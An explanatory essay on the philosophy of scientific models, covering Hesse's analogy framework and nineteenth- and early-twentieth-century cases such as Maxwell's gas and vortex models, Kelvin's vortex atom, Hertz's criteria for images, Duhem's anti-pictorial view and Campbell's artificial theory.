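# How pictorial models in science are justified

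## What a pictorial model is and what accepting one involves

A pictorial model describes a hidden system as if it were something familiar that people can imagine. Physicists have described a gas as a crowd of flying balls, an atom as a small solar system and an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. Some researchers now describe the inside of a neural network, a computer program that learns from data, as a set of circuits. No one can simply look and see whether any of these descriptions is right.

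Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century about what justifies accepting a pictorial model. Such models have both helped and misled scientists. Comparing light with sound and water waves helped physicists develop a working theory of light, but it also convinced them that light must travel through a substance, the ether. They gave up the ether after Einstein introduced relativity.

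Neither "model" nor "pictorial" has a settled technical sense. Frigg's *Models and Theories* (2022) repeats the philosopher Nelson Goodman's complaint that people will call almost anything a model, including a quadratic equation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* lists pictorial representations among "physical models", but says that a physical model need not be a material object. Other authors would class the same examples as "analogical" models. So it helps to distinguish pictorial models from related kinds, even though the boundaries are not sharp.

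A set of equations alone is not a pictorial model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of a leaky tap by researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who suspected that the time between drops was not random and that each interval influenced the next. They pictured the forming drop as a block hanging on a spring. When the spring stretches to a critical length, part of the block breaks off, and the amount depends on how fast the block is moving. They then wrote equations relating position, velocity and mass, and ran them on a computer. The resulting plot of the states the system passes through looked much like the one they had reconstructed from laboratory data, a match that the encyclopedia counts as a small degree of confirmation. The equations contain only variables and constants, and someone could write them down and test them without picturing anything.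 Philosophers were long reluctant to call equations models. Research on chaos in the 1980s weakened that reluctance because it often used equations without a physical picture.

A scale model differs from a pictorial model because it is the same kind of thing as its original. A small wooden car in a wind tunnel is a solid shape in moving air, like the real car, and the engineer assumes that the same laws govern both. Even so, measurements don't always change in proportion to size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a ship modelled at a scale of 1:100. The real ship does not meet one hundred times the water resistance of the model, and engineers have to study separately how the two are related. A gas and a table of billiard balls are different kinds of thing, so the assumption that the same laws govern both needs its own defence.

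Photographs, X-rays and scans can also show something hidden, but they do so because light or some other signal travelled from the thing to an instrument. Someone who doubts the image can ask about the optics and the calibration. No such signal produced the billiard balls a physicist imagines. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because scientists usually clean up their measurements. An astronomer tracing a planet's path throws out the faulty points and draws a smooth curve through the rest, and philosophers call the result a model of the data. Particle physicists go further. Their detectors register charged particles, and the physicists infer the paths of the neutral ones, so an image of a particle collision is partly a recording and partly a hypothesis.

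None of this settles whether a given picture is good. People say "it's just a model" to mean that an idea is speculative or known to be false. Frigg sets that usage aside, arguing that we have to know what a model is before asking how well the evidence supports it.

### Source, target and the three analogies

In the billiard-ball picture of a gas, the balls are the source, the familiar system the picture comes from. The gas is the target, the system the picture is meant to describe. The balls fly about, collide and bounce off the walls of their container. Many small impacts on a wall add up to a steady push, which corresponds to the pressure of the gas, and faster balls correspond to a hotter gas. Physicists tested this picture hard in the nineteenth century, with mixed results.

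No one attributes every feature of billiard balls to gas molecules. The British philosopher Mary Hesse, whose *Models and Analogies in Science* remains the standard reference, sorted the features into three groups, using terms that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the features that source and target are known to share. Balls and molecules both have mass, and both move. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as colour, which billiard balls have and molecules lack. Lord Kelvin, according to the essay *Models in science*, admitted that he saw little red balls in movement when he worked on the theory of gases, though the theory included their movement and not their colour.

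The neutral analogy consists of the remaining features of the source, which the target may or may not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the cross section, roughly the size of the obstacle that one particle presents to another, which governs how often they collide. The picture leads us to ask whether molecules resemble hard balls in this respect, but the picture alone is not enough to tell.

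Features move from one group to another as people learn more. The physicist Niels Bohr pictured the atom as a nucleus with electrons travelling around it in fixed orbits. His model worked well for hydrogen, which has one electron, so it had a positive analogy with hydrogen. Physicists didn't yet know whether it would work for other atoms, so that question was part of the neutral analogy until they tried the model on atoms with more than one electron and it failed.

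Hesse set out analogies in a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest case, a comparison that someone might draw up when wondering whether there are people on the Moon:

| Earth (source) | Moon (target) |
|---|---|
| spherical | spherical |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere |
| humans | ? |

Each row gives a horizontal relation, a similarity or difference between the two systems. Each column gives vertical relations, connections between features of the same system, which for Hesse are usually causal. The table shows why both kinds of relation matter. The Earth and Moon are similar in shape, but a planet's shape has little to do with whether people live on it. They differ in atmosphere, which matters because people need air. Someone who only compared rows would count one similarity and one difference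 and wrongly conclude that the evidence was evenly balanced.

The gas fits the same layout. Balls correspond to molecules across the rows, and impacts on the wall correspond to pressure. In the column for the balls, greater speed causes harder and more frequent impacts. The physicist hopes to find a matching connection in the other column, where heating a gas in a closed vessel raises its pressure. People seem to give such connections priority even without training in philosophy. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) cite evidence that adults interpreting an analogy tend to keep relations and leave out attributes such as colour.

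### Material and formal analogy

Source and target can resemble each other in different ways. Hesse calls an analogy material when the two have similar observable properties and people noticed the similarity before they had a theory of the target. In her example of sound and light, echoes are like reflections, loudness is like brightness, and pitch is like colour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) points out, people recognised the likeness between echoes and reflections long before anyone had a detailed theory of either.

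A formal analogy holds where source and target obey equations of the same form, whether or not they are alike in any other way. Electric current in a wire obeys Ohm's law,

Δv = iR,

where Δv is the difference in voltage between the two ends of the wire, i is the current and R is the wire's resistance. An ideal fluid in a pipe obeys Poiseuille's law,

Δp = V̇k,

where Δp is the difference in pressure between the ends of the pipe, V̇ is the volume of fluid that passes each second and k is a constant for that pipe. Put pressure for voltage, flow for current and k for R, and one law turns into the other.

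The shared equations let the physicist apply results from one system to the other with almost no extra work. When two wires are joined end to end, the same current i runs through both and the voltage differences add up. The total difference is iR₁ + iR₂ = i(R₁ + R₂), so the pair behaves like one wire whose resistance is the sum of the two. The same algebra holds for two pipes joined end to end, with k₁ + k₂ in place of R₁ + R₂. But the algebra carries over only what follows from the shared equations and assumptions. For example, water runs out of a full pipe when it is cut, whereas cutting a wire stops the current.

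The two kinds of analogy can occur together. Physicists eventually found that sound and light also share a mathematical form, in which pitch corresponds to colour. Hesse thought it important that people could recognise the material likeness independently of the mathematics.

It is unclear exactly where the border between formal and material analogy runs. John Norton objects in *The Material Theory of Induction* that Hesse's test needs clear rules for what counts as "observable" and as prior to theory, and that such rules are hard to find. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that ping-pong balls blowing about in a box have a formal analogy with an ideal gas but no material analogy. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on models lists mass, which is not a purely mathematical property, among the things that billiard balls and molecules share. These claims are compatible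 if "material" means strictly observable, because nobody sees the mass of a molecule, but they conflict if it covers every property that is not purely mathematical. The difference matters because a scientist who keeps only the formal analogy keeps the equations but gives up the picture.

### Pursuit, acceptance and belief

Asking whether a picture is justified can mean asking whether it is worth working on (pursuit), whether it is good enough to use for some purpose (acceptance), or whether it is true (belief). The same picture can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

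Of the ways to accept a model, pursuing it requires the least justification. When Charles Darwin proposed natural selection, he drew an analogy with breeders, who choose which animals will have offspring. He wrote to his former teacher John Henslow in 1860 that this analogy, together with what was known of the struggle for existence, made his hypothesis probable "in some very slight degree", and he asked whether he could then try it out on a large number of facts. Some historians dispute that the letter captures how Darwin reasoned, but it describes well what pursuit requires.

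The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on analogy separates two easily confused meanings of "plausible". Calling a hypothesis plausible can mean assigning it a degree of belief, which can rise or fall with the evidence. It can also mean that the hypothesis has passed a first screening and deserves investigation, which is not a matter of degree. A scientist can reasonably spend a year on an idea that she thinks will probably fail, if the idea is easy to test or success would be valuable.

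Accepting a model means taking it as established for some purpose. Physics textbooks often use frictionless surfaces, though no one believes they exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that ignoring friction is a poor approximation for two blocks of iron sliding past each other but a much better one for skis on an icy slope. The idealisation is the same in both cases, so whether to accept it depends on the purpose. Similarly, an engineer may use the billiard-ball picture to calculate the pressure in a tank without having an opinion on whether molecules are hard or round.

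Believing a picture is a commitment about the target itself, so someone who believes the billiard-ball picture holds that a gas really does consist of small separate bodies in motion. Nobody believes the negative analogy, and a careful believer has to say which of the remaining features she believes in. Scientific realists think that a model's success can justify such beliefs. Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of that view, replies that even if scientists' terms for unobservable things happened to refer to something real, we would have no way of knowing it. On his view, a scientist can accept a picture and work with it for a lifetime without believing what it depicts beyond the observable.

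### Prediction and accommodation

A model can agree with a fact in two ways. It accommodates the fact if its maker used it to build or adjust the model, and predicts the fact if its maker did not. Some philosophers reserve "prediction" for facts that nobody knew at the time, while others include known facts that the maker did not use.

Suppose a physicist does not know how large the balls in the gas picture should be. She picks the diameter that makes the calculated viscosity of the gas, its resistance to flowing, match the measured value. If the same diameter also gives the correct rate at which one gas spreads through another, the picture agrees with a measurement she did not use to choose the diameter.

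Fitting known data is often easy. Any five measurements taken at different times lie on the curve of some polynomial of degree four or lower. They also lie on infinitely many other curves, which differ away from the measured points, so the data alone do not determine which curve to choose. A fitted curve is enough when a physicist only wants a summary of the observations, but it gives no picture of what produced them.

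Whether successful prediction earns a model more credit than successful fitting is itself in dispute, and prediction is only one of the grounds that scientists and philosophers have offered for accepting a picture. The main candidates are these:

- Prediction: the model gives correct results about facts that its maker did not use.
- Explanation: it makes clear why the target behaves as it does.
- Prior plausibility: existing knowledge gives some reason to take it seriously before any test.
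- Simplicity: it needs few parts, assumptions or adjustable numbers.
- Intelligibility: people can grasp it and reason with it.
- Resemblance: the target is like the source in more than the form of its equations.
- Fit with the mechanism: the parts of the picture, and what they do to one another, correspond to real parts and processes in the target.
- Fruitfulness: work on it leads to new questions, experiments and theories.

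A model can score high on one of these and low on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on models notes that cheap computing power tempts scientists to build elaborate simulations with too many adjustable parameters, which may match observation better without improving understanding of the underlying mechanism. Economists and ecologists keep using "toy models" with two or three components, though these usually predict rather poorly.

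## Pictures tested in nineteenth-century physics, 1855–1894

### A gas as colliding balls

In *Illustrations of the Dynamical Theory of Gases* (1860), the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell worked out how a huge number of "small, hard, and perfectly elastic spheres" would behave if they interacted only by colliding. He wrote that if the spheres behaved as gases do, this would establish "an important physical analogy" that might improve our knowledge of matter. If experiments disagreed, the theory would still be consistent with itself but could not explain gases.

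Pressure is the easiest property to calculate. Imagine a cubical box of side L that holds N balls, each of mass m, and follow one ball as it moves towards the right-hand wall with speed vₓ in that direction. The ball bounces back without losing speed, so its momentum changes by 2mvₓ. It then has to cross the box and return, a distance of 2L, before it hits the same wall again, which takes a time 2L/vₓ. Its average push on the wall is the change in momentum divided by the time:

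2mvₓ ÷ (2L/vₓ) = mvₓ²/L.

N balls push N times as hard as the average ball. The pressure p is the total push divided by the area of the wall, L². Since L³ is the volume V of the box,

pV = Nm × (average of vₓ²).

The balls have no preferred direction, so motion towards and away from this wall accounts for one third of their average squared speed. Call that average v², and the result is

pV = (1/3)Nmv².

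This short derivation ignores collisions between the balls. Maxwell included them by using the average distance a ball travels between collisions, and found that the answer did not depend on that distance.

The formula gives the speed of molecules that no one could see. Nm/V is the density of the gas, ρ, so v = √(3p/ρ). Air at 15 °C and ordinary atmospheric pressure has p = 101,325 pascals and ρ = 1.225 kilograms per cubic metre, which makes v about 498 metres per second. With the spread of speeds that Maxwell derived, the plain average speed is about 8 per cent lower, at 459 metres per second. Maxwell's figure for air at about this temperature was 1,505 feet per second, which is also 459 metres per second.

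None of this was strong evidence for the picture. The formula yields Boyle's law, that halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure, as long as v² stays the same. To bring in temperature, Maxwell had to assume that v² rises in proportion to the absolute temperature, because the known gas laws require it. Daniel Bernoulli, John Herapath, James Joule, August Krönig and Rudolf Clausius had already explained the same laws by similar reasoning. Maxwell relied less on fitting assumptions to known laws when he argued that collisions between two kinds of ball bring their average mv² to the same value. It follows that two gases at the same pressure and temperature have equal numbers of molecules in equal volumes, which agreed with a law that chemists already used.

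### One success and one failure

Viscosity gave the picture a harder test. When one layer of gas slides over another, balls wander between the layers. Those from the faster layer speed up the slower one, those from the slower layer hold back the faster one, and the exchange acts like friction. Maxwell calculated the coefficient of viscosity as

μ = (1/3)ρlv,

where l is the average distance between collisions and v now stands for the plain average speed. Adding more balls raises ρ, but it also puts more obstacles in each ball's way and shortens l in the same proportion. A gas twice as dense has twice as many balls carrying momentum between the layers, and each carries it half as far. The density cancels out, so thin air should resist a slowly moving object as much as dense air does.

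Maxwell called this consequence "very startling" and said the only experiment he knew of did not seem to confirm it. According to the historical essay *New Foundations Laid by Maxwell and Boltzmann*, he expected it to refute the kinetic theory, the theory that a gas consists of molecules in motion. He also used a measured viscosity of air to calculate that l was about 1/447,000 of an inch. This was accommodation, because he fitted l to an existing measurement. The measurement was also poor, and his own later value for the viscosity was nearly twice as large.

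Maxwell made the test himself and reported it in *On the Viscosity or Internal Friction of Air and Other Gases* (1866). He hung three glass disks, each about ten and a half inches across, from a steel wire inside a sealed vessel, with fixed glass plates above and below each disk. He set the disks twisting slowly back and forth and watched through a telescope as friction made the swings smaller. In one run, with almost all the air pumped out, the swings shrank to about 69 per cent of their previous size every six minutes. Some of that loss came from the wire, so he measured the wire's share by repeating the experiment with the disks pressed together, which left two surfaces rubbing against the air instead of six.

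At a given temperature, the swings died away at the same rate whether the air pressure was half an inch of mercury or 30 inches, although the air was sixty times denser at the higher pressure. Maxwell had predicted this from the picture without using the fact to build it. He doubted the prediction himself, and the earlier evidence was against it, so its success was unusually strong support for the picture.

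Maxwell pointed out that the viscosity would be independent of density whatever molecules do when they come close together, so the result didn't show that molecules are like hard balls. Changing the temperature is a more direct test of hardness. If molecules are hard balls, the viscosity should rise only in proportion to their speed, and so to the square root of the absolute temperature. Maxwell heated the vessel with steam and compared air at 185 °F with air at 51 °F. The absolute temperature was 1.26 times as high, so hard balls should have given a viscosity about 1.12 times as high, but he measured a viscosity 1.26 times as high.

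Maxwell gave up the hard surfaces and assumed instead that two molecules repel each other with a force that varies as the inverse fifth power of the distance between them, which makes viscosity proportional to temperature. In 1860 he had remarked that replacing the balls with points that repel each other very suddenly at close range would not change the results, but a gradual repulsion did change them. He had also fitted the new force to a single set of measurements, which Sutherland called inaccurate in 1893. By then experimenters had found that viscosity varies as a power of the temperature, ranging from about 0.7 for hydrogen to about 1 for less perfect gases. Neither the balls, which require a power of 0.5, nor Maxwell's new force fitted all the gases. Maxwell had also considered Victor Regnault's measurements, which showed that the pressure of most dense gases falls below the value given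 by Boyle's law. To produce that shortfall, molecules would have to attract one another as well as bounce off one another.

Specific heats caused deeper trouble. The specific heat of a gas is the heat needed to warm a given quantity of it by one degree. It is larger at constant pressure than at constant volume, because a gas that expands as it warms also does work. In the kinetic theory, the ratio of the two depends on f, the number of independent ways a molecule can hold energy. For a smooth ball f is three, one for each direction of travel, and for a body that also spins about three axes it is six.

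Maxwell's mechanics implied that the energy spreads equally, on average, over all of these ways. The energy of travel is (1/2)Nmv², which by the pressure formula equals (3/2)pV, so the total energy is (f/2)pV. Heating the gas at constant volume has to supply only the rise in that total. Heating it at constant pressure also has to supply the work of expansion, which equals the rise in pV. The ratio of the specific heats is therefore

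(f/2 + 1) ÷ (f/2) = (f + 2)/f.

In kinetic theory, the ratio of a gas's two specific heats is (f + 2)/f, where f is the number of ways a molecule can hold energy. Smooth balls have three, which gives 5/3, or 1.67, but the measured ratio for air was about 1.41. In 1860 Maxwell had hoped that rotating molecules would match the measurements better, because rotation stores extra energy, but they have six ways of holding energy, which gives 8/6, or 1.33. He couldn't fix this by changing the mass, size or speed of the molecules, because none of these appears in the formula. In the 1870s Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that rigid molecules of a suitable shape have exactly five ways, which gives 1.40. But the light that gases emit suggested that molecules also vibrate, which should raise f and lower the ratio. Physicists needed quantum theory to explain why the measured ratio didn't reflect this extra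 energy.

So within a few years the same picture had a striking success and a clear failure. *Thermodynamics and the Kinetic Theory* lists the clash with specific heats as one of two basic problems for the theory. The other was irreversibility. Collisions between balls could run equally well backwards, but mixed gases do not separate again. A physicist could not have decided what to do by counting successes against failures, because the results depended on different parts of the picture. The viscosity result depended on molecules carrying momentum from place to place, and the specific heats depended on what goes on inside a molecule. It was reasonable to trust the picture about the first and distrust it about the second, although both calculations used the same mechanics.

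A mathematical error could also produce a wrong answer. In *On the Dynamical Theory of Gases*, Maxwell acknowledged errors in his own 1860 treatment of heat conduction, which Clausius had found, and in his treatment of diffusion. Physicists who disliked such risks could turn to thermodynamics, the general theory of heat and work. It explained many of the same phenomena without assuming anything about what matter consists of, and it made progress on chemical questions that had troubled atomists.

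### Maxwell's fluid, vortices and idle wheels

Maxwell changed pictures over the course of his work on electricity and magnetism. Michael Faraday had described magnets and charges as surrounded by lines of force, like the lines that iron filings form around a magnet. In *On Faraday's Lines of Force* (presented in 1855 and 1856), Maxwell compared these lines to tubes carrying an incompressible fluid. When fluid flows steadily out of a point, the same amount must cross every sphere around that point each second. A sphere of radius r has an area of 4πr², so the fluid's speed falls off as 1/r², as does the electric force around a charge.

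Maxwell called this a physical analogy, meaning a partial similarity between the laws of two sciences that allows each to illustrate the other. In Hesse's terms it was a formal analogy. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had already found a similar analogy between electric attraction and heat flow. Maxwell described the fluid as a collection of imaginary properties and did not suggest that electricity was such a fluid. He recommended the fluid because many people find it easier to reason about than bare algebra.

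*On Physical Lines of Force*, which Maxwell published in parts in 1861 and 1862, was more ambitious. He now imagined that the space around a magnet is full of tiny spinning cells, or vortices, with their axes along the lines of force. A spinning cell widens in the middle and shortens along its axis, so the lines pull along their length and push one another apart, just as Faraday had said they do.

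Neighbouring cells that spin in the same direction would rub, because their touching surfaces move in opposite directions. Engineers who want two gears to turn the same way put a small idle wheel between them. Maxwell put a layer of small round particles between the cells for the same purpose, and identified the particles with electricity. If the cells on one side of the layer spin faster than those on the other, the particles move along, and this movement is an electric current. If a changing magnet speeds up one row of cells, the particles pass the motion on to the next row. The push on the particles corresponds to the voltage that Faraday had found when he moved a magnet near a wire.

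In an insulator the particles cannot travel, but Maxwell supposed that they can shift a little and twist the cells out of shape. A medium that springs back from a twist can carry transverse waves, in which the parts move at right angles to the direction of the wave. The speed of such a wave is the square root of the ratio of the medium's elasticity to its density. As EPFL's account of the paper explains, Maxwell got the number he needed to calculate this speed from an 1856 experiment in which Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch measured the same electric charge both by its effect at rest and by its effect in motion.

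The ratio gave a wave speed of 310,740,000 metres per second. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light as 314,858,000 metres per second by sending a beam through a gap in a fast toothed wheel and finding how fast the wheel had to turn for a tooth to block the returning light. The two figures differ by 1.3 per cent. Maxwell used them again in his 1865 paper, from which physics.info reproduces them. In a letter reprinted by Today in Science History, he had given figures that were closer still, 193,088 miles per second for his waves and 193,118 for light. The modern value is about 299,792,000 metres per second, so both measurements were too high and their agreement was partly luck.

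Maxwell concluded that light consists of waves in the same medium that produces electricity and magnetism. He wrote in the letter that the coincidence was "not merely numerical", because he had worked out his formulae in the country before he saw Weber's number. That makes it a prediction, but it is harder to say how much the cells and wheels contributed to it. The history of electricity posted on Superphysics mentions that Gustav Kirchhoff, who did not use a vortex model, had already been impressed by the close agreement between the electrical ratio and the speed of light. The vortex paper also introduced the displacement current, a term in the equations for the small shift of electricity in an insulator. Bartha notes that scholars still dispute what part analogy played in that discovery.

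Maxwell never claimed that the idle wheels existed. He offered them as a provisional and rather awkward device, and in a letter of 1867 he compared the whole mechanism to an orrery, a clockwork model of the planets. An orrery reproduces the planets' motions, but this is not evidence that gears move the real planets. Similarly, his vortices showed that some mechanism could produce the phenomena of electricity and magnetism, but not which mechanism does.

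Maxwell left the wheels out of *A Dynamical Theory of the Electromagnetic Field* (1865). He still assumed an elastic medium whose parts affect one another's motion, and which stores energy in both its motion and its displacement. In a wave, the energy passes back and forth between these two forms. Faraday had found that magnetic force rotates the plane in which polarised light vibrates. Maxwell accepted Thomson's argument that this would be impossible if the medium were still, so he concluded that something in it moves.

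The equations gave the same wave speed without the wheels. They also implied new connections between optics and electricity. The square of a transparent substance's refractive index, which measures how strongly it bends light, should equal the product of two numbers that describe its electrical and magnetic behaviour. Electrical conductors should absorb light and therefore generally be opaque. These results can be derived without cells or idle wheels. Many other arrangements of hidden parts could produce the same connections, so evidence for the equations was not evidence for the wheels in particular.

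Heimann (1970), in *Maxwell and the modes of consistent representation*, argues that each of Maxwell's electrical theories represents nature in a different way. Maxwell treated the imaginary fluid as an aid to calculation and the vortices as a possible mechanism. In his 1865 theory, he made claims about energy and motion but left the mechanism open, though he continued to believe in the medium itself, the ether. Physicists later abandoned the ether, so philosophers still argue about what Maxwell's success shows.

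### Kelvin's models

Thomson thought a physicist should specify the mechanism behind a phenomenon. In lectures in Baltimore in 1884, he said that he was never satisfied until he could make a mechanical model of a thing, and that he could not grasp the electromagnetic theory of light because he had no such model. To explain why glass bends some colours more than others, he described a molecule as a set of nested shells with springs between them. Such shells vibrate most readily at certain rates, so they respond differently to light of different colours. He didn't believe that molecules contain springs, but he treated being able to make such a model as the test of whether he understood the phenomenon. The French physicist Pierre Duhem later attacked this demand for models.

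William Thomson had higher hopes for the vortex atom. In 1867 he proposed that atoms are vortex rings in the ether, something like smoke rings. Hermann von Helmholtz had proved that such rings can never form or break up in a fluid without friction. The proposal would therefore explain why atoms last for ever without assuming that they are hard lumps. Rings can also form knots, so each chemical element might be a different knot, and the ways a ring vibrates might account for the colours of light that each element emits. The picture needed only one fluid and the laws of motion.

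However, the vortex theory gave hardly any numbers to compare with experiment. The mathematics of vortices in three dimensions was extremely difficult, and Thomson could not prove that his rings were stable. By about 1890 he had lost confidence in the idea. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine*, suggest that the theory also failed because atoms have internal structure that its methods cannot usefully investigate. That helps explain why no one revived the theory, but it can't be why Thomson gave it up, since J. J. Thomson (no relation) identified the electron only in 1897.

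Ratti and Zuchowski also say that the picture failed to generate a fruitful research strategy. This is a fair criticism within physics, but Thomson's friend Peter Guthrie Tait began to classify knots in the hope of classifying the elements, and his tables became a starting point for the mathematical theory of knots.

### Hertz's three criteria

The German physicist Heinrich Hertz produced and detected electric waves in the late 1880s, which persuaded most physicists that Maxwell's equations were right. When he tried to say what Maxwell's theory was, the best answer he could find was Maxwell's system of equations. Several physical pictures led to these equations, and he counted them all as versions of one theory.

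In the introduction to *The Principles of Mechanics*, published in 1894 shortly after his death, Hertz took up the general question of how scientific images are justified. He wrote that scientists form images of things and choose them so that whatever follows logically from the image corresponds to what follows in nature from the thing. For example, if an image of a pendulum implies that it will reach the far side of its swing in one second, the real pendulum has to do so. Hertz thought that an image need not resemble the thing in any other way, and that we cannot find out whether it does. Lützen's *Mechanistic Images in Geometric Form* credits Hertz's view that physics gives images of the world, not its true design, with preparing the way for the modern idea of a model.

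Many images can meet this basic requirement, so Hertz gave three criteria for judging them:

- An image is *logically permissible* if it does not contradict the laws of thought.
- It is *correct* if its essential relations do not contradict the relations between external things.
- It is *appropriate* to the degree that it is distinct and simple. The more distinct of two images captures more of the essential relations of the object. Of two equally distinct images, the simpler has fewer superfluous relations, which correspond to nothing in the object.

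Hertz thought that logic settles the first question once and for all. Experience settles the second, but only for the experience we have so far. The third has no definite answer. People can disagree about it, and different images may suit different purposes.

Hertz used these criteria to compare three versions of mechanics. The usual version, Newton's, starts from space, time, mass and force. Hertz agreed that it was correct as far as anyone knew, but he found its idea of force obscure. When someone whirls a stone on a string, the hand pulls the stone inwards and, according to textbooks of the time, the stone pulls back with a centrifugal force. Hertz asked whether this force was anything more than the stone's inertia, which the laws of motion had already taken into account. He decided that the obscurity came from the way people presented mechanics and that a careful statement could remove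 it.

His complaint about simplicity went further. When a piece of iron lies at rest on a table, according to the usual version, every atom of the iron is subject to gravitational, electrical, magnetic and other forces from a vast number of other atoms, and these forces balance so exactly that the iron stays where it is. The account gives the correct result, but it relies on a great many forces that make no difference to what anyone observes.

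A second version replaced force with energy and avoided much of this excess. But Hertz argued that its main law, Hamilton's principle, gives false results for a ball that rolls over a surface without slipping. A defender could reply that no real ball rolls without any slipping. Hertz also thought it hard to define energy as if it were a substance, since part of it depends only on the positions of bodies.

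Physicists could not choose between such versions on grounds of correctness, because the same observed motions follow from more than one of them. If adding balanced forces to an image changes none of its testable consequences, no experiment can give a reason to leave them out. The same holds for Maxwell's idle wheels. Someone who prefers the barer image has to appeal to simplicity, which Hertz treated as a matter of the image's usefulness. Hertz's own version and the usual one, however, differed over which relations in nature are exactly constant, and he expected that sufficiently accurate measurements could eventually show at least one of the two versions to be wrong.

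Hertz's version used only space, time and mass. Under its single law, roughly stated, an isolated system moves at a constant speed along the straightest path that the connections between its parts allow. Where other physicists saw a force, Hertz assumed a rigid connection to hidden masses, which he called "confederates concealed beyond the limits of our senses". These simple foundations required a large amount of invisible machinery. Helmholtz, his former teacher, complained in his preface to the book that Hertz had given no examples of how the machinery was supposed to work, as *Mechanics without Mechanisms* recounts. Physicists went on using forces. *The reception of Heinrich Hertz's principles of mechanics by his contemporaries* (Mulligan, 1998) describes Hertz's book as almost forgotten among physicists today.

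## Whether a theory needs a picture at all, 1906–1930

Hertz thought that an image only has to give the right consequences, and he left the choice among such images partly to convenience. Pierre Duhem went further and argued that a finished theory needs no image. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* quotes his recollection that he began his studies at the École Normale in Paris as a "convinced partisan of mechanism", meaning that he expected physics to explain things by matter in motion. But he went on to work largely in thermodynamics, where he could calculate a great deal without saying what matter consists of.

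In *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), Duhem defined a physical theory as a system of mathematical propositions, deduced from a few principles, that represents a group of experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible. The gain is economy. For example, the law sin i = n sin r can replace a whole book of measured angles for light bending as it passes from air into water. Here i and r are the angles between the ray and the perpendicular in air and in water, and n is about 1.33. A theory condenses laws in the same way, by putting them in order and letting a physicist derive them from a few principles instead of memorising each one.

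Duhem denied that a physical theory explains. To explain, in his sense, is to uncover the reality behind appearances, and experiments show only appearances. A physicist who offers a mechanism must first decide what matter is, a metaphysical question. Followers of Aristotle, Descartes and Newton gave incompatible accounts of why a magnet attracts iron, and no measurement settled which was right. All of them could have accepted the same law for the strength of the attraction.

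Duhem was scathing about mechanical models. The British physicist Oliver Lodge had filled a book on electricity with cords, pulleys, drums and toothed wheels, and Duhem complained that he had expected to enter the orderly home of reason, "but we find ourselves in a factory". He blamed the English mind, which he considered broad but weak, and this part of Duhem's book has aged badly. His complaint about William Thomson is more serious. Thomson would use one mechanism to explain one property of matter and an incompatible mechanism to explain the next. Duhem admitted that this isn't illogical if the models are only aids. But then the models together don't describe anything, and a physicist who has the equations can discard them.

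Duhem's objections extended beyond visual imagery. According to *Duhem on Maxwell*, he found vector algebra and quaternions, two compact mathematical notations, as objectionable as mechanical models and for the same reasons.

### What Duhem allowed

Liston's *Duhem* (2017) describes Duhem as arguing against explanatory theories and for theories that give a natural classification, an ordering that reflects real relations among the things classified. A zoologist aims for something similar when grouping whales with mammals and not with fish. Duhem thought that physicists could not prove that their classification was natural, but that successful prediction made them believe it was. His example was Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. Siméon Poisson deduced from it that a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a small round disk, which seemed absurd. François Arago looked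 for the spot and found it. An arbitrary arrangement of known laws would have been very unlikely to yield an unknown one.

Duhem also gave analogy a large part in discovery, perhaps the largest of any method. He meant comparing two theories, each already in abstract form. In the 1820s Georg Ohm applied Joseph Fourier's mathematics of heat conduction to electricity, with voltage in place of temperature and electric current in place of heat flow. This is a formal analogy in Hesse's sense, and Ohm did not need to imagine anything flowing. Duhem thought that mechanical models had contributed much less. According to the German encyclopedia entry *Modell*, he held that models based on analogy can guide research, but that a physics resting mainly on models is inferior and provisional, because physics aims at general, abstract principles.

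Duhem's view suits the ether, which physicists discarded while keeping Maxwell's equations, but it suits atoms badly. From 1908 Jean Perrin studied tiny grains of resin suspended in water and found that they thin out with height, as the air does. From the rate of thinning he calculated how many molecules a standard quantity of gas contains, and quite different methods gave roughly the same number. Wilhelm Ostwald, a chemist who had long opposed atoms, changed his mind, but Duhem, who died in 1916, never did. A physicist who had followed Duhem's advice and dropped the molecules would have had no reason to compare these measurements, since all they have in common is that they count molecules.

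### Campbell's artificial theory

The English physicist Norman Campbell thought that theories without analogies were worthless. In *Physics: The Elements* (1920), he divided a theory's propositions into two sets, the hypothesis and the dictionary. The hypothesis states relations among certain ideas, but by itself implies nothing measurable. The dictionary connects some of those ideas with measurable quantities.

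In the theory of gases, the hypothesis concerns N points of mass m whose coordinates change as those of elastic bodies would in a box of side l. The dictionary equates l with the side of the vessel, Nm with the mass of the gas, the average squared speed v² with a constant times the absolute temperature T, and the rate at which the points transfer momentum to a wall with the force on that wall. The hypothesis yields pV = (1/3)Nmv², and the dictionary turns this into the law that pV is proportional to T. Not every idea needs a dictionary entry, as the encyclopedia article *Campbell, Norman Robert (1880–1949)* points out, and the position of a single molecule has none.

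Campbell then made up a theory of the same form. Its hypothesis contains two constants, a and b, and two variables, c and d, which are always equal. Its dictionary has two entries:

- (c² + d²)a is the electrical resistance R of a piece of pure metal.
- cd/b is the absolute temperature T of the same piece.

Because c equals d, R is 2ac² and T is c²/b. Dividing one by the other gives

R/T = 2ab.

Since a and b are constants, the resistance of the metal is proportional to its absolute temperature. This law was already known, and is roughly true of pure metals at ordinary temperatures. The deduction is faultless, and the theory has both a hypothesis and a dictionary, but nobody would say it explains why hot copper conducts worse than cold copper. Campbell remarked that a schoolboy could produce any number of such theories.

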